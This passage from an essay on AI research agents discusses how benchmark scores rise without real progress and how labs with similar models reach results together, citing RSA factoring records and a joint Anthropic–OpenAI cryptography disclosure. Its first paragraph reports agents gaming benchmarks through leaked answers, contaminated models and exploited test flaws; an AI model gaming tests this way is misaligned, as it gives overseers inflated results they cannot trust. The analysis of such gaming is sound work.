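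Scores can also rise without any progress. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks in another benchmark, and it beat the best published result on 11. They checked the code and found that five of those 11 results relied on leaked answers, contaminated models or other unfair advantages. Wen's agents also found several ways to raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the test. A larger group has more chances to find such a flaw, and keeping the best-scoring result makes a flawed one more likely to be chosen.

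### Laboratories that arrive together

Laboratories with similar models now also produce results close together in time. In September 2026, the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in 16 days. RSA is a widely used encryption method that relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, which PostQuantum.com published that month, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 with Claude. In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and used idle machines.

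The two results are not strict duplicates, because the numbers differ, and by the usual formula the larger one takes about two and a half times as much work. Judged by the record alone, Lu's work brought the first improvement in six years forward by 16 days. Weis's result raised the record further, and nobody knows how long the next attempt would have taken without him. The dates don't show that Weis worked independently of Lu's announcement. But both used the same public software and agents able to adapt it, so a near tie is easy to explain in the way Ogburn and Thomas explained the steamboat.

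The more consequential case became public on December 5, 2026, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The two companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so it is not public whether they found the same weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of the AES cipher.

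If the two companies found the same weaknesses, either would have found them without the other, and the benefit of having both search was a confirmation and a discovery that came earlier by whatever time separated the two. If the weaknesses are different, each company found something the other had missed. Cunningham and Shetty's tree gives some reason to expect overlap. When two companies' models improve at about the same time, the same apples come within reach of both, and each company is likely to pick them first because they are the easiest new ones. As long as the methods stay secret, a third laboratory with a comparable model could also repeat the work without knowing it.
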